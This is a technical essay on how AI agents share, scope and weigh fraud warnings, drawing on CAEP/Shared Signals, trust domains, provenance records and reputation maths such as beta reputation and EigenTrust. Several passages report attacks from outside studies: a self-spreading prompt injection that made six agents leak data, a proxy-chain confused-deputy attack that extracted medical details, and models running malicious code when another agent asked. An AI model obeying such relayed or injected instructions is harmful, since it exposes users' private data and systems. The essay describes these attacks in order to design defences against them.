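The support agent can combine the useful parts of these options by choosing a description of the observed conduct from a fixed list, attaching a number with a stated meaning, and pointing to the evidence without quoting it. Its warning to the data-export agent might contain nine fields.

| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Sessions on account 48213 that signed in with a password alone |
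| Observed conduct | Requested a refund to a new bank account; gave a wrong address, then the right one; asked how to get the full order history |
| Evidence reference | Support log entry 7731, with its fingerprint |
| Confidence | 8% probability of an impostor, from investigated past flags |
| Task context | Refund request; identity in doubt |
| Original reporter | The company's support agent |
| Issue time | 7 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
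| Expiry | 8 October 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Signature | Made with the support agent's current key |

The warning covers more than one session but less than the whole account. It still applies if the impostor starts a new conversation with the stolen password. The real customer can exempt themselves from it by entering a code sent to the phone on file, which the impostor probably can't do.

The conduct field lists what the support agent saw and leaves out the word "fraud", so the data-export agent can allow for an innocent explanation. The 8% confidence is worth sending, though it may look too low, because the data-export agent can put it straight into the sharing rule with its own costs. It would then probably ask for a code, whereas a "high risk" label might have led it to refuse. An agent that reads the warning later can see from the task context that the doubt concerns identity.

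If the refunds agent forwards the warning, it should keep the original reporter's name, so that a recipient doesn't count two copies as two observations. The expiry time limits how long a mistake can last if nobody corrects it. The signature shows that nobody altered the warning on the way, but not that it is correct.

### The Shared Signals Framework

Companies already exchange signed notices much like this one. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets one organisation's system send security events about users, devices and sessions to another's. The two systems, called the transmitter and the receiver, agree on which types of event to stream. The transmitter sends each event as a signed message called a Security Event Token.

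Two profiles define what the events mean. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes during a session, such as a revoked login or a device that no longer meets company rules. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers account security. According to API Evangelist's *Shared Signals Framework*, RISC events include a compromised credential, a disabled account and a recycled identifier, meaning one that now belongs to somebody else. Recipients could learn from a recycled-identifier event that an agent's name had been reassigned.

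CAEP's risk-level-change event comes closest to the warning in the example. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) requires the event to give the subject's current risk level (low, medium or high) and the subject's type, such as user, device or session, and recommends including a reason. The surrounding message identifies the issuer, the intended receiver and the time of issue. A subject can combine several identifiers, so that a revocation applies only to sessions that match a given user, device and customer organisation.

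The event therefore has fields for five of the nine items in the minimal warning: subject, conduct, reporter, issue time and signature. It defines no field for an evidence reference, a numerical confidence, a task context or an expiry, so a transmitter that revises its assessment has to send a second event with a lower level. CAEP's optional explanations are free text, which an administrator reads in a conventional system. A language-model agent that reads them could obey instructions hidden in the text.

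CAEP messages also carry a transaction identifier that links events with the same underlying cause. According to OpenID Foundation's *CAEP ability hype train*, the identifier prevents one incident from setting off a chain of further events. Agents could use such an identifier to recognise copies of the same warning.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved SSF, CAEP and RISC as final specifications in September 2025. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *Why CAEP matters now*, lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters, though he co-wrote CAEP and his company sells products that use it. Adoption can also be limited, as when Google Workspace's *Available in closed beta* (2025) announced a receiver for CAEP events that only selected customers could try.

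Another document, meant to make different companies' CAEP products work together, is still unfinished. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) opened the review in July 2026, but on 15 September the working group decided to revise the text and restart the review. The new reviews take 75 days in total, so members can't vote before the end of November.

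Work on applying the framework to AI agents is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 the working group discussed what would count as a relevant event for an agent, how to revoke an agent's session and what harm revoking it might do. In *Call notes*, Tulshibagwale (2025) records one member's view that "We might need to define new events for agents". Gupta's 2026 example uses privately defined event types for anomalous behaviour and attempts to gain extra privileges. A receiver at another company would not recognise either without a prior agreement.

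Kasselman and colleagues use the existing CAEP and RISC events unchanged. Any participant, including an agent or a tool, may subscribe to them, and a recipient should reduce the subject's access when it receives notice of a revocation or a higher risk. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has since adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version.

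The least settled matter is how to name an agent so that another company can recognise it. *Call notes and homework* (Babeanu, 2026) shows that an OpenID group was still collecting possible methods in January 2026. By June, according to minutes from the IETF (2026), a search had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, more than one person could read. For now, the kitchen-equipment company and its supplier could use standard software to exchange CAEP events about customers' accounts, but they would have to agree between themselves how to identify each other's agents.

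## Setting the boundaries a warning may cross

The support agent wrote its warning about account 48213 for the data-export agent, but the refunds agent could also use it, and perhaps the supplier's ordering agent could too. Which agents should receive the warning depends on who has authority over each agent and whether that agent must obey the warning or may judge for itself.

### Trust domains and compartments

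A trust domain ends where one authority's control ends, so the supplier's ordering agent is outside the company's domain. A company can contain several domains, because Gradient Institute counts any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, even a division or team.

Compartmentalisation divides a domain further by separating agents, data and permissions, so that a fault or a piece of information in one part does not reach the others by default. The company could draw the compartments according to how many strangers can send text to each agent and how much harm the agent could do if an attacker controlled it. The support agent is the easiest to attack because it reads messages from anyone, and the data-export agent can release every customer's records. They therefore belong in separate compartments, joined by a channel that carries only a few kinds of message, such as a request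 about one account, a warning, or a correction to an earlier warning.

Filtering that channel isn't enough if information can get around it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination between agents. Each layer has its own trust boundary, and Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If the support and data-export agents share a long-term memory, a false suspicion can pass between them through it, however carefully the company filters their messages. The belief in the missing contact list spread similarly, through a shared file.

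Instructions are also a weak boundary for a language model. Gradient Institute cites a test in which models summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit instructions to protect it. A company that wants to withhold a warning from an agent should therefore keep it out of everything the agent can read, rather than tell the agent not to use it.

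### Who can vouch for a reporter and settle a dispute

Gradient Institute defines its three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The tier determines who can vouch for a warning's reporter and who can rule on the warning if it is disputed.

| Tier | Who can vouch for the reporter | Who can settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The organisation, which knows each agent directly | The organisation's own managers |
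| Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules | A shared identity system that ties each agent to a member | An arbitrator named in the agreement, or the platform's operator |
| Open environment: no central authority | Nobody by default; at most, an issuer of credentials that both sides choose to accept | Nobody with authority over both agents |

Suppose the data-export agent's logs contain signs that most of the support agent's warnings are wrong. Under singular governance, a manager can compare both agents' logs, investigate the customers and correct whichever agent is at fault. The manager can do this only if the logs record which agent did what, so Gradient Institute recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own identity and a named owner.

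Under federated governance, an identity system can confirm that a warning came from the company's support agent and that the company has accepted the common rules, but not that the agent is good at spotting impostors. Gradient Institute also recommends that members sign records of their own agents' actions. Signing commits each member to its account of what happened but, as with a signed warning, doesn't prove the account is true.

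If the company and the supplier later disagree about a warning, each may have records suggesting that its own agent behaved correctly. Their agreement should therefore set out who settles the dispute and which reading of the rules prevails. It should also define its terms, because two organisations can use the same field, such as "authorised", to mean different things. For example, "high risk" might mean "ask for a code" at the company and "refuse" at the supplier.

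Gradient Institute offers two options to organisations whose agents operate in an open environment. They can lock their agents down, with narrow goals and few tools, so that a dishonest counterparty gains little. Or they can give their agents more freedom but have them deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs a widely trusted issuer of agent credentials, which does not exist yet. Revoking a credential is also difficult, because the issuer has no reliable way to reach everyone who might check it. A reporter expelled from a scheme for sending false warnings might therefore be able to send more until its old credential expired.

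One company can be in several tiers at once, because the tier depends on which two agents are interacting. The company's own agents are under singular governance, but the caller may be a stranger's agent, which the company doesn't govern. Gradient Institute warns that designers of systems built for human customers can overlook this. The company and the supplier are in the federated tier only if they have agreed on rules for their agents. A contract that covers only prices and delivery dates gives nobody the power to rule on a disputed warning.

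### Three rules for a border

At each border between compartments or domains, a designer can block everything, let a warning cross as evidence that the recipient judges for itself, or let a verdict cross that the recipient must follow. The table shows how each of these rules would affect the support agent's warning.

| Rule | Between the company's agents | From the company to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
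| Nothing crosses | The data-export agent knows nothing of the suspicion and may release the order history | The ordering agent treats the customer like any other |
| A warning crosses as evidence | The data-export agent sees the 8% estimate and asks for a code | The ordering agent checks its own records and may confirm the delivery address |
| A verdict crosses and binds | The data-export agent must refuse, even if the customer could prove who they are | The ordering agent must hold back the customer's replacement part |

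Inside the company, agents should share this warning as evidence for the recipient to weigh. About 11 in 12 flagged callers are genuine, so a binding refusal would mostly hurt honest customers. A verdict should be binding when the recipient could add nothing by reconsidering it. For example, if the company's security staff confirm that someone has stolen the support agent's key, every other agent should reject that key at once.

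The case for a binding verdict is even weaker at the supplier. Suppose an impostor could divert a replacement part worth $120, and withholding the part from a genuine customer costs $30. If 8.3% of flagged orders come from impostors, a binding refusal prevents an average of about $10 in theft per flag but costs about $28. If the ordering agent instead confirms the address, using $2 worth of the customer's time, and this stops 80% of impostors, it prevents about $8 in theft per flag.

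A company's verdict can reasonably bind a supplier on matters the company has the right to decide. If the company withdraws an agent's authority to place restocking orders, the supplier should stop accepting that agent's orders immediately, because only the company can decide who buys on its behalf. But the company has no right to decide which customers the supplier serves.

If the supplier's agents hold nothing an impostor would want, the best rule is to share no warnings about customers with them, and data-protection law may require this anyway. If the company did send a mistaken warning, it would also need the supplier's cooperation to remove it.

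The supplier might also forward the warning to its own partners. Microsoft Research suggests hop limits, which cap how many times agents can pass a message on. A limit of one would let the warning reach the supplier and go no further, if the supplier's software enforces it.

### What compartments contain and what they hide

Compartments can limit the damage from a compromised agent. In another staged attack, Microsoft Research sent one agent a message asking it to disclose private data and forward the message to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test, and every one disclosed data. It circulated for more than 12 minutes and used over 100 language model calls, until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent had picked the next recipient from a directory. If the researchers had divided the six into three isolated pairs, the message could have reached only two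 of them.

The same separation would also have stopped a useful warning from reaching the other four. Compartments can also hide patterns that aren't visible from inside any one of them. Suppose a thief asks five shops for refunds to the same bank account, using a different customer's name at each. Each shop sees one customer with a new bank account, which is common. Only someone who could compare the requests would notice the repeated account number. Split requests are hard to detect for the same reason.

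Organisations can sometimes share a pattern without sharing the records behind it. Gradient Institute describes a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. Gradient Institute gives no figure for the improvement, and the trial doesn't show whether language-model agents could do the same.

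Within one company, a central monitor could receive short records from every compartment, such as the time and type of each request and a coded form of the bank account number. It would send warnings only to the agents that need them, and agents couldn't search its store. A compromised support agent would then learn nothing about requests elsewhere. But an attacker who controlled the monitor could study all the traffic and send false warnings everywhere, so the monitor needs stronger protection than any agent it watches and shouldn't use a language model to read text that callers wrote.

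### How a request loses its original caller

An agent can check who sent it a request and still not know who originated the request. Microsoft Research demonstrated this with an attack it calls a proxy chain. An attacker, Alice, wanted personal information that an agent called Bob held for its owner. Alice sent one message to another agent, Charlie, and never contacted Bob. In the message, Alice claimed that Charlie was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's setup and report back.

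Charlie replaced Alice's message with its own friendly questionnaire, which contained no trace of Alice. Over five messages, Bob disclosed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, and Charlie passed them all to Alice. Neither Bob's owner nor Charlie's had approved this.

A warning about Alice would not have helped Bob, because as far as Bob could tell, the request came from Charlie, and a warning about Charlie would have blamed an agent that Alice had deceived. According to Microsoft Research, the pattern was visible only to someone tracing messages across the network. The demonstration doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. Agents elsewhere on the platform also relayed private messages to the attacker and forwarded invented security alerts to their owners, so false warnings can travel through intermediaries too.

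Bob was a confused deputy, the security term for a party that has access and is tricked into using it for someone who doesn't. Gradient Institute recommends narrowing permissions at each delegation and checking authority again before each privileged action. In its example, a buyer cuts an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. Risk levels also go out of date. If the support agent becomes suspicious after forwarding a refund request, the refunds agent should see the new risk level before it pays.

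To make this possible, each request needs a record that stays with it along the chain. The record should name the original caller, the task and every agent that has handled the request. It should also give the caller's current risk level and identify the agent that set it. Ordinary software should copy the record, because a language model might rewrite it or leave part out. Each agent should sign what it adds, so that later agents can't alter earlier entries unnoticed. The design resembles taint tracing, an established technique that labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label through every later step.

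When the support agent forwards the refund request, the record would show account 48213, a sign-in with only a password, and an 8% probability that the caller is an impostor. The refunds agent would then treat the request as one from a caller whose identity is in doubt, not as one from a trusted colleague. Forwarding the request should never lower the risk level by itself, but if the refunds agent asks for a code and the caller enters it correctly, the agent can lower the level and record why.

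If the record is missing, the recipient should treat the original caller as unknown, even if it knows the last agent in the chain. Under this rule, Bob would not have given Charlie medical details without first asking its owner. A record naming Alice would have helped only if Bob also checked whether Alice had a right to the information. An intermediary can also lie about who contacted it, and its signature would show only that it made the claim.

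The company could send the supplier the same record without revealing the customer's name, by using a reference that only the company can match to an account. The supplier would still rely on the company to identify the caller correctly.

### The minimum and the product

A chain also raises the question of how much to trust the agents that passed the request along. Suppose a request passes through three agents, and the recipient trusts them at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. It could give the whole chain the lowest of these values, 0.4, or multiply them:

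**0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288**

If the recipient requires at least 0.3, it accepts the request under the minimum rule and rejects it under the product rule.

The product is correct if each number is the probability that an agent passes the request on faithfully, all three agents must do so, and their failures are independent. The first two agents then both succeed 72% of the time, and the third succeeds in 40% of those cases, giving 28.8%.

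Taking the minimum assumes that failures overlap as much as possible, so that the weakest agent fails whenever either of the better ones does and the better agents add no risk. The chain can never be more reliable than its weakest agent, so 0.4 is the highest possible value. If the three agents never failed on the same request, their failure rates of 10%, 20% and 60% would add up to 90%, and the chain would work only 10% of the time. A recipient that doesn't know how the failures are related knows only that the true figure is between 0.1 and 0.4.

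The overlap depends partly on how the agents were built. Three agents that use the same language model may misread the same request, which moves the true figure from the product towards the minimum. Agents from different companies may fail more independently.

The two rules also give different results for long chains. For ten agents trusted at 0.9 each, the minimum is still 0.9 but the product is about 0.35. The minimum therefore doesn't reflect the risk of adding more intermediaries, while the product may be too low for a chain whose extra steps all run on the same reliable software.

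If the values are grades rather than probabilities, multiplying them is meaningless. A grade of 0.4 might mean "new supplier, no complaints yet". Taking the minimum is then reasonable, because it requires every agent in the chain to meet the standard for the task. For an important decision, the recipient can often avoid the calculation by contacting the original caller or reporter directly.

Neither rule covers the caller's honesty. Three reliable agents can faithfully relay an impostor's request, so the recipient should keep the caller's risk level separate from its own trust in the chain.

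### Whether models obey other agents more readily than people

If models check requests from other agents less carefully than requests from users, an attacker can gain by sending a request through another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 models that were current in July 2025 run a malicious program. Seventeen ran it at least once when the request came directly from a user, and 15 when it was in a document the agent had retrieved. All 18 ran it when another agent made the request.

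Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the request in the document but carried it out for another agent. Llama 4 was also the only model to resist the direct request. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The results don't show how much more often models obey other agents than users. The researchers tested each model up to 18 times on each route and counted it as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model that complied with 5% of attempts would have about a 60% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 independent attempts. So a model that obeyed users occasionally and other agents every time could get the same result on both routes.

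The agent that received the request in the peer test also had a different job, which was only to carry out the other agent's instructions. It may have complied because of that role rather than because it trusted agents more than people. A better test would keep the agent and its job the same, change only the sender, and report how often the agent complied.

More recent studies don't make this comparison, but they show that newer agents also obey requests they should question. In a 2026 laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, and one such request led an agent to disclose 124 email records. The agents refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious. Microsoft Research showed agents following harmful instructions from other agents, but did not test the same instructions from users.

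Microsoft Research recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input. A designer can also put the important checks in software outside the model. For example, the refunds agent's payment system could enforce the same spending limit and require the same code whether the request came from a customer or the support agent.

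## Weighing and combining warnings from other agents

An agent that receives a warning usually already knows something about the subject or about similar subjects, so it has to decide how much the warning should change its estimate. Researchers developed methods for this long before language models, and most of them require only simple arithmetic.

### Counting direct experience

The recipient's own dealings with a subject are the best place to begin, because no reporter can distort them. Suppose the support agent has asked the supplier's ordering agent for ten delivery dates, of which eight were right and two wrong. The plain success rate is 80%, but a plain rate would also give 100% after a single correct date. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid such overconfidence with a slightly different estimate. If r outcomes were good and s were bad, the probability that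 the next one will be good is

**(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)**

For the delivery dates, this gives 9 / 12, or 0.75. The formula works as if the agent had seen one good and one bad outcome before it started counting, so a subject with no history gets 0.5. A subject with one good outcome gets 0.67, and one with 100 good outcomes and no bad ones gets 0.99. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the counts. The formula gives the mean of that distribution.

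The counts don't have to be whole numbers. An agent can record a partly satisfactory deal as half a good outcome and half a bad one, and it can give expensive deals more weight than cheap ones. This makes it harder to build a good rating on small deals and then use it to cheat on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales.

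A single number hides how much evidence lies behind it. One good outcome out of two gives 0.5, and so does 100 out of 200, though the recipient should be much more willing to revise the estimate based on two. Subjective logic, a notation that Jøsang developed, therefore splits an opinion into three shares that add up to 1:

- belief, b = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief, d = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty, u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

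One good outcome out of two gives the opinion (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), where the last number is the uncertainty. With 100 good outcomes out of 200, the uncertainty is only about 0.01.

Another weakness of the beta formula is that it assumes the subject's probability of behaving well never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. This matters for software agents because an agent's behaviour can change overnight if its owner updates the model. Jøsang and Ismail handle change with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the judging agent multiplies its old counts each time it adds a new outcome.

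Suppose the ordering agent gives 50 correct dates, and then an update makes it give 10 wrong ones. Without forgetting, its rating is still 0.82. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the rating drops to 0.37. But good evidence fades at the same speed, so even a perfect record can't raise the rating above 0.92.

### Discounting a reporter's opinion

Often the recipient has little or no experience of the subject and has to rely on another agent's. The usual justification is trust transitivity. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, by Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, gives the basic case. If Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Claire and recommends her to Alice, then Alice will also trust Claire. But Alice should trust Claire less than Bob does, because Bob may be wrong.

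Suppose the ordering agent warns the support agent about a courier company's booking agent. The ordering agent has booked eight collections through it. One went well and seven went badly, so the ordering agent's opinion of the booking agent is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The support agent's opinion of the ordering agent as a reporter is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which corresponds to about four sound reports and less than one unsound report.

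If b₁, d₁ and u₁ are the recipient's opinion of the reporter, and b₂, d₂ and u₂ are the reporter's opinion of the subject, the discounted opinion is

**b = b₁ × b₂**

**d = b₁ × d₂**

**u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂**

In the example:

- belief is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- disbelief is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The reporter's praise and criticism are both scaled down according to its trustworthiness, and the weight they lose is added to uncertainty. Multiplying b₁ by b₂ is the product rule for chains of agents, so it also assumes that errors in the two opinions are independent.

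Jøsang and Ismail show that an opinion can also be turned back into counts. The discounted opinion is worth about 0.2 good outcomes and 1.6 bad ones, so the support agent gives seven reported bad collections less weight than two it had seen itself. The beta formula then gives the booking agent a rating of 0.32, while the ordering agent, which saw the failures, rates it 0.2.

If the support agent has experience of its own, it adds those counts to the ones from the warning. Three successful bookings alone would give a rating of 0.80, and the warning would lower it to 0.62.

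Discounting also limits how much one reporter can gain by exaggerating. If the support agent has a belief of 0.6 in the ordering agent, it will never count the ordering agent's complaints as more than three bad outcomes, even if the ordering agent reports 1,000. The limit applies to each reporter separately, so it does not protect against one party that has earned trust under many names.

An agent's opinion of a reporter should rest on the reporter's past reports, not on its other work. Jøsang and Ismail weight each participant's feedback by that participant's reputation in the same system, which treats the two as the same. An agent that always gives correct delivery dates may still be a poor judge of couriers. The support agent should therefore keep one set of counts for the ordering agent's delivery dates and another for its warnings.

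Warnings that carry a probability need to be checked as a group. The support agent flags callers as 8% likely to be impostors, so most of its warnings will concern genuine customers even if its estimates are accurate. If the data-export agent counted each of those warnings as a mistake, it would soon ignore an accurate reporter. It should instead check whether about 8% of the flagged callers turn out to be impostors.

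The beta formula also treats an unknown subject as equally likely to behave well or badly. That may be tolerable for a courier's agent, but it is far too pessimistic about callers if only one in 1,000 is malicious. A fuller version of subjective logic adds a base rate, the probability that applies when there is no evidence, and splits the uncertainty in that proportion. If 99.9% of comparable subjects were harmless, the discounted opinion in the example would give 0.06 + 0.52 × 0.999, or 0.58, instead of 0.32.

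### Why a bad reporter's warning is not a recommendation

Suppose the support agent has learned that the ordering agent's warnings are worthless, so its opinion of the ordering agent is (0, 1, 0). Any warning from the ordering agent then produces (0, 0, 1), which is complete uncertainty. It would usually be a mistake for the support agent to treat such a warning as proof that the subject is safe.

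Most unreliable reporters are careless or confused, so their warnings have little connection with the truth. If a reporter flags 5% of malicious callers and 5% of harmless ones, its flag doesn't change the probability that a caller is malicious. A flag would be evidence of innocence only if the reporter flagged a larger share of harmless callers than of malicious ones. A slanderer that accuses only honest competitors might do this, but the recipient would need a record of its accusations to know, and the slanderer could change its targets at any time.

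Treating a distrusted reporter's warnings as evidence of the opposite would also create an easy attack. An impostor could get an agent with a terrible record to denounce account 48213, and every recipient would trust the account more.

The recipient's opinion of a reporter with no record is (0, 0, 1), so that reporter's warnings have no effect either. In one of Jøsang and Ismail's simulations, 50 favourable ratings from such reporters left the subject's rating unchanged. An attacker therefore gains nothing by inventing new reporters, but a genuine newcomer's first warning also has no effect. The recipient can still respond to that warning with a simple check, such as sending a code to the customer's phone, and use the result to start the newcomer's record.

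### EigenTrust and a network of raters

The recipient of a warning has to know something about the reporter to discount it. In a large network it often doesn't, so it has to ask other agents about the reporter, and then ask about those agents too. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed a way to do this for every peer in a file-sharing network at once in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003).

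Each agent first scores every other agent based on its own dealings with them. It subtracts the number of bad outcomes from the number of good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. This step, called normalisation, prevents a dishonest agent from gaining influence simply by giving its allies enormous scores.

The table shows three agents, A, B and C, with the share that each gives to the others.

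| Rater | Share given to A | Share given to B | Share given to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 good, 2 bad: 0.75 | 3 good, 1 bad: 0.25 |
| B | 4 good, 0 bad: 1 | – | 1 good, 4 bad: 0 |
| C | 2 good, 0 bad: 0.5 | 2 good, 0 bad: 0.5 | – |

All three agents start with a trust score of one third. In each round, every agent divides its current score among the others according to these shares. After one round, A has all of B's third and half of C's, for a score of 0.5. The next round uses the new scores, so the opinions of trusted agents count for more.

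| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.115 |
| Final | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

The scores soon settle, and in this network they would reach the same final values from any starting point. These final values form the principal eigenvector of the table of shares, which gives the method its name. Kamvar and colleagues also interpret the scores using an imaginary visitor who moves from agent to agent, choosing each step according to the current agent's shares. An agent's score is the fraction of time the visitor spends with it.

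A group of agents that trust only one another can trap this visitor. Suppose C has one good dealing with a fourth agent, D, and that D and a fifth agent, E, give all their trust to each other. Once the visitor reaches D, it only moves between the two, so D and E eventually collect all the trust in the network.

Kamvar and colleagues prevent this with pre-trusted peers, a few agents that the designers have good reason to trust from the start. At every step, the visitor has a fixed chance of jumping back to one of them. If A is pre-trusted and the chance is 20%, D and E together end up with about 8% of the trust instead of all of it. The protection depends on choosing these peers well, because a malicious one would receive trust at every step.

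EigenTrust does not pass on distrust, however. B had four bad dealings with C and one good one, a net result of −3, but the method turns this into zero. C would have the same score if B had never met it, or if B had had 400 bad dealings with it instead of four. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the normalised scores don't distinguish between a bad experience and no experience.

Simulations of EigenTrust show that it can work well despite this. The simulated network had 63 well-behaved computers, three of them pre-trusted, and malicious computers that made up as much as 70% of the total. The malicious computers always supplied fake files and gave good ratings to others that did the same. With EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fake, and 5% would have been bad even without malicious computers, because honest users make mistakes.

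The malicious computers failed because they rarely received good ratings, so the others seldom chose them. This works when the recipient can choose among many sources, but the data-export agent has to respond to whoever calls. A known thief and a first-time customer would both score zero, but the agent needs to treat them differently.

The scores are also relative. They add up to 1 across the whole network, so each agent's score tends to fall as more agents join. A fixed threshold such as "refuse anyone below 0.1" would soon stop being useful. Equal scores don't show whether two agents are both excellent or both mediocre.

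The method also assumes that computers supplying authentic files will rate others honestly. An agent that does its own work well but gives false ratings would therefore have more influence than it should.

### An enemy's enemy

If agents pass on distrust, the system's designer has to decide what it implies along a chain of agents. Suppose A distrusts B, and B distrusts C. If trust is +1 and distrust is −1, multiplying the two distrust values gives +1, so A should trust C, on the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend.

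Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) explain in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* that when A distrusts B and B distrusts C, whether A should trust C depends on why A distrusts B. If A and B want opposite things, B's enemies may well suit A. But if A thinks B has poor judgement, and even B has a low opinion of C, then A should perhaps distrust C even more. An entry that says only "distrust" doesn't record which reason applies.

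Multiplication also produces absurd results when opinions form a loop. If A trusts B, B trusts C, and C distrusts A, then multiplying around the loop leads A to distrust itself. If the multiplication is repeated enough times, these derived opinions can overwhelm the ones that agents formed from their own experience.

Guha and colleagues compared three ways of handling distrust: ignoring it, letting it travel as far as trust does, or letting it travel a single step. Under the one-step rule, trust can pass through several agents, and the last of them can contribute its distrust of a subject, but nobody uses the distrusted subject's own opinions. Subjective logic treats a distrusted reporter similarly, by disregarding its opinions.

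They tested these rules on data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. The data covered 131,829 people and 841,372 ratings, about 85% of which expressed trust. They hid one rating at a time and tried to predict it from the others, repeating this for 3,250 ratings with each of 81 combinations of methods.

The best combination used one-step distrust and was wrong 6.4% of the time, while always guessing "trust" would have been wrong about 15% of the time. On a smaller set with equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, it was wrong 14.7% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing "trust".

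The table compares the three rules with every other setting the same as in the best combination.

| Treatment of distrust | Error on all hidden ratings | Error on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Travels one step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Travels as far as trust | 7.9% | 18.0% |

The difference between the rules looks modest here partly because of the last step, which turned each numerical score into a yes or no based on which people with similar scores the user had already marked as trusted or distrusted. So even the method that otherwise ignored distrust used some of it at the end. With a cruder last step and the same mixture of ways to pass on trust, ignoring distrust was no better than guessing on the balanced set, while one-step distrust was wrong about 25% of the time.

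Letting distrust travel as far as trust could also make predictions much less accurate. One combination that followed only direct chains of trust and distrust was wrong 36.5% of the time, far worse than always guessing "trust". But with another way of combining short and long chains, letting distrust travel that far sometimes worked as well as the one-step rule or slightly better. Guha and colleagues recommend one-step distrust in most cases because it is reliable and easy to compute.

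The one-step rule is a sensible default for a warning system. The data-export agent can accept the support agent's warning about a caller, but it should draw no conclusion from whom the caller likes or dislikes. The evidence for this is limited, because a reviewer on Epinions might distrust another for writing poor product reviews, which is very different from suspecting theft. The experiment also measured how well the methods predicted people's opinions of one another, and those opinions may have been unfair.

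### Two flags, or one flag twice

A recipient that gets two warnings about the same caller also has to work out whether they are based on two observations or one. The answer can greatly change how likely the caller is to be malicious. In the earlier example, the support agent flagged 90 malicious callers and 999 harmless ones, so 8.3% of flagged callers were malicious.

Suppose the refunds agent then checks all these flagged callers with its own detector, which also catches 90% of malicious callers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the support agent's, it flags 81 of the 90 malicious callers and about ten of the 999 harmless ones. About 89% of the callers flagged by both agents (81 of 91) are therefore malicious.

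Suppose the refunds agent only repeats the support agent's warning. It flags the same 90 malicious callers and the same 999 harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged caller is an impostor is still 8.3%. A recipient that counted the copy as an independent flag would wrongly rate the caller as almost certainly an impostor.

This can easily change what the recipient does. The supplier's ordering agent stood to lose a $120 part to an impostor or $30 by refusing a genuine customer, so holding back the part prevented more harm than it caused only if the probability of an impostor was above 20%. The agent would be right to hold back the part if that probability was 89%, but not if it was 8.3%.

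Two agents can also observe a caller separately and still make the same mistakes, for example because they run on the same language model. The table shows how a second flag becomes less valuable as the agents share more mistakes. The refunds agent still catches 90% of the malicious callers that the support agent flagged, except in the last row, where it copies every flag.

| Share of the support agent's false flags that the refunds agent repeats | Probability that a caller with both flags is malicious |
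|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 89% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% (copied warning) | 8.3% |

Even a genuine second observation can add little evidence. If the two agents share half their mistakes, the second flag raises the probability only from 8.3% to 14%, and the ordering agent should still send the part.

The beta formula has the same weakness. Jøsang and Ismail state that feedback must be independent and counted only once. If a recipient adds the courier's one good and seven bad outcomes ten times, the rating falls from 0.2 to 0.13. The fall in uncertainty, from 0.2 to about 0.02, does more harm. The recipient becomes very sure of an opinion that still rests on eight collections, and later good behaviour will barely change it.

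### Recognising copies

If forwarded warnings keep the original reporter's name and the evidence reference, the recipient can group those that point to the same log entry and count each group once. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2010) took a more general approach using argumentation, a form of reasoning that tracks where the data behind each conclusion came from. If two arguments against a caller both lead back to support log entry 7731, the recipient can see that they rest on a single observation.

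Matching references isn't enough to detect a repeated warning if an agent drops the references or writes a new summary. Comparing the wording would catch a crude copy, but a language model can easily paraphrase a warning without adding information. The recipient can ask the second reporter what it observed itself, when, and in which session. An agent that dealt with the caller should be able to point to its own log entry. If the second reporter can describe only the support agent's observations, the recipient should give its warning no additional weight.

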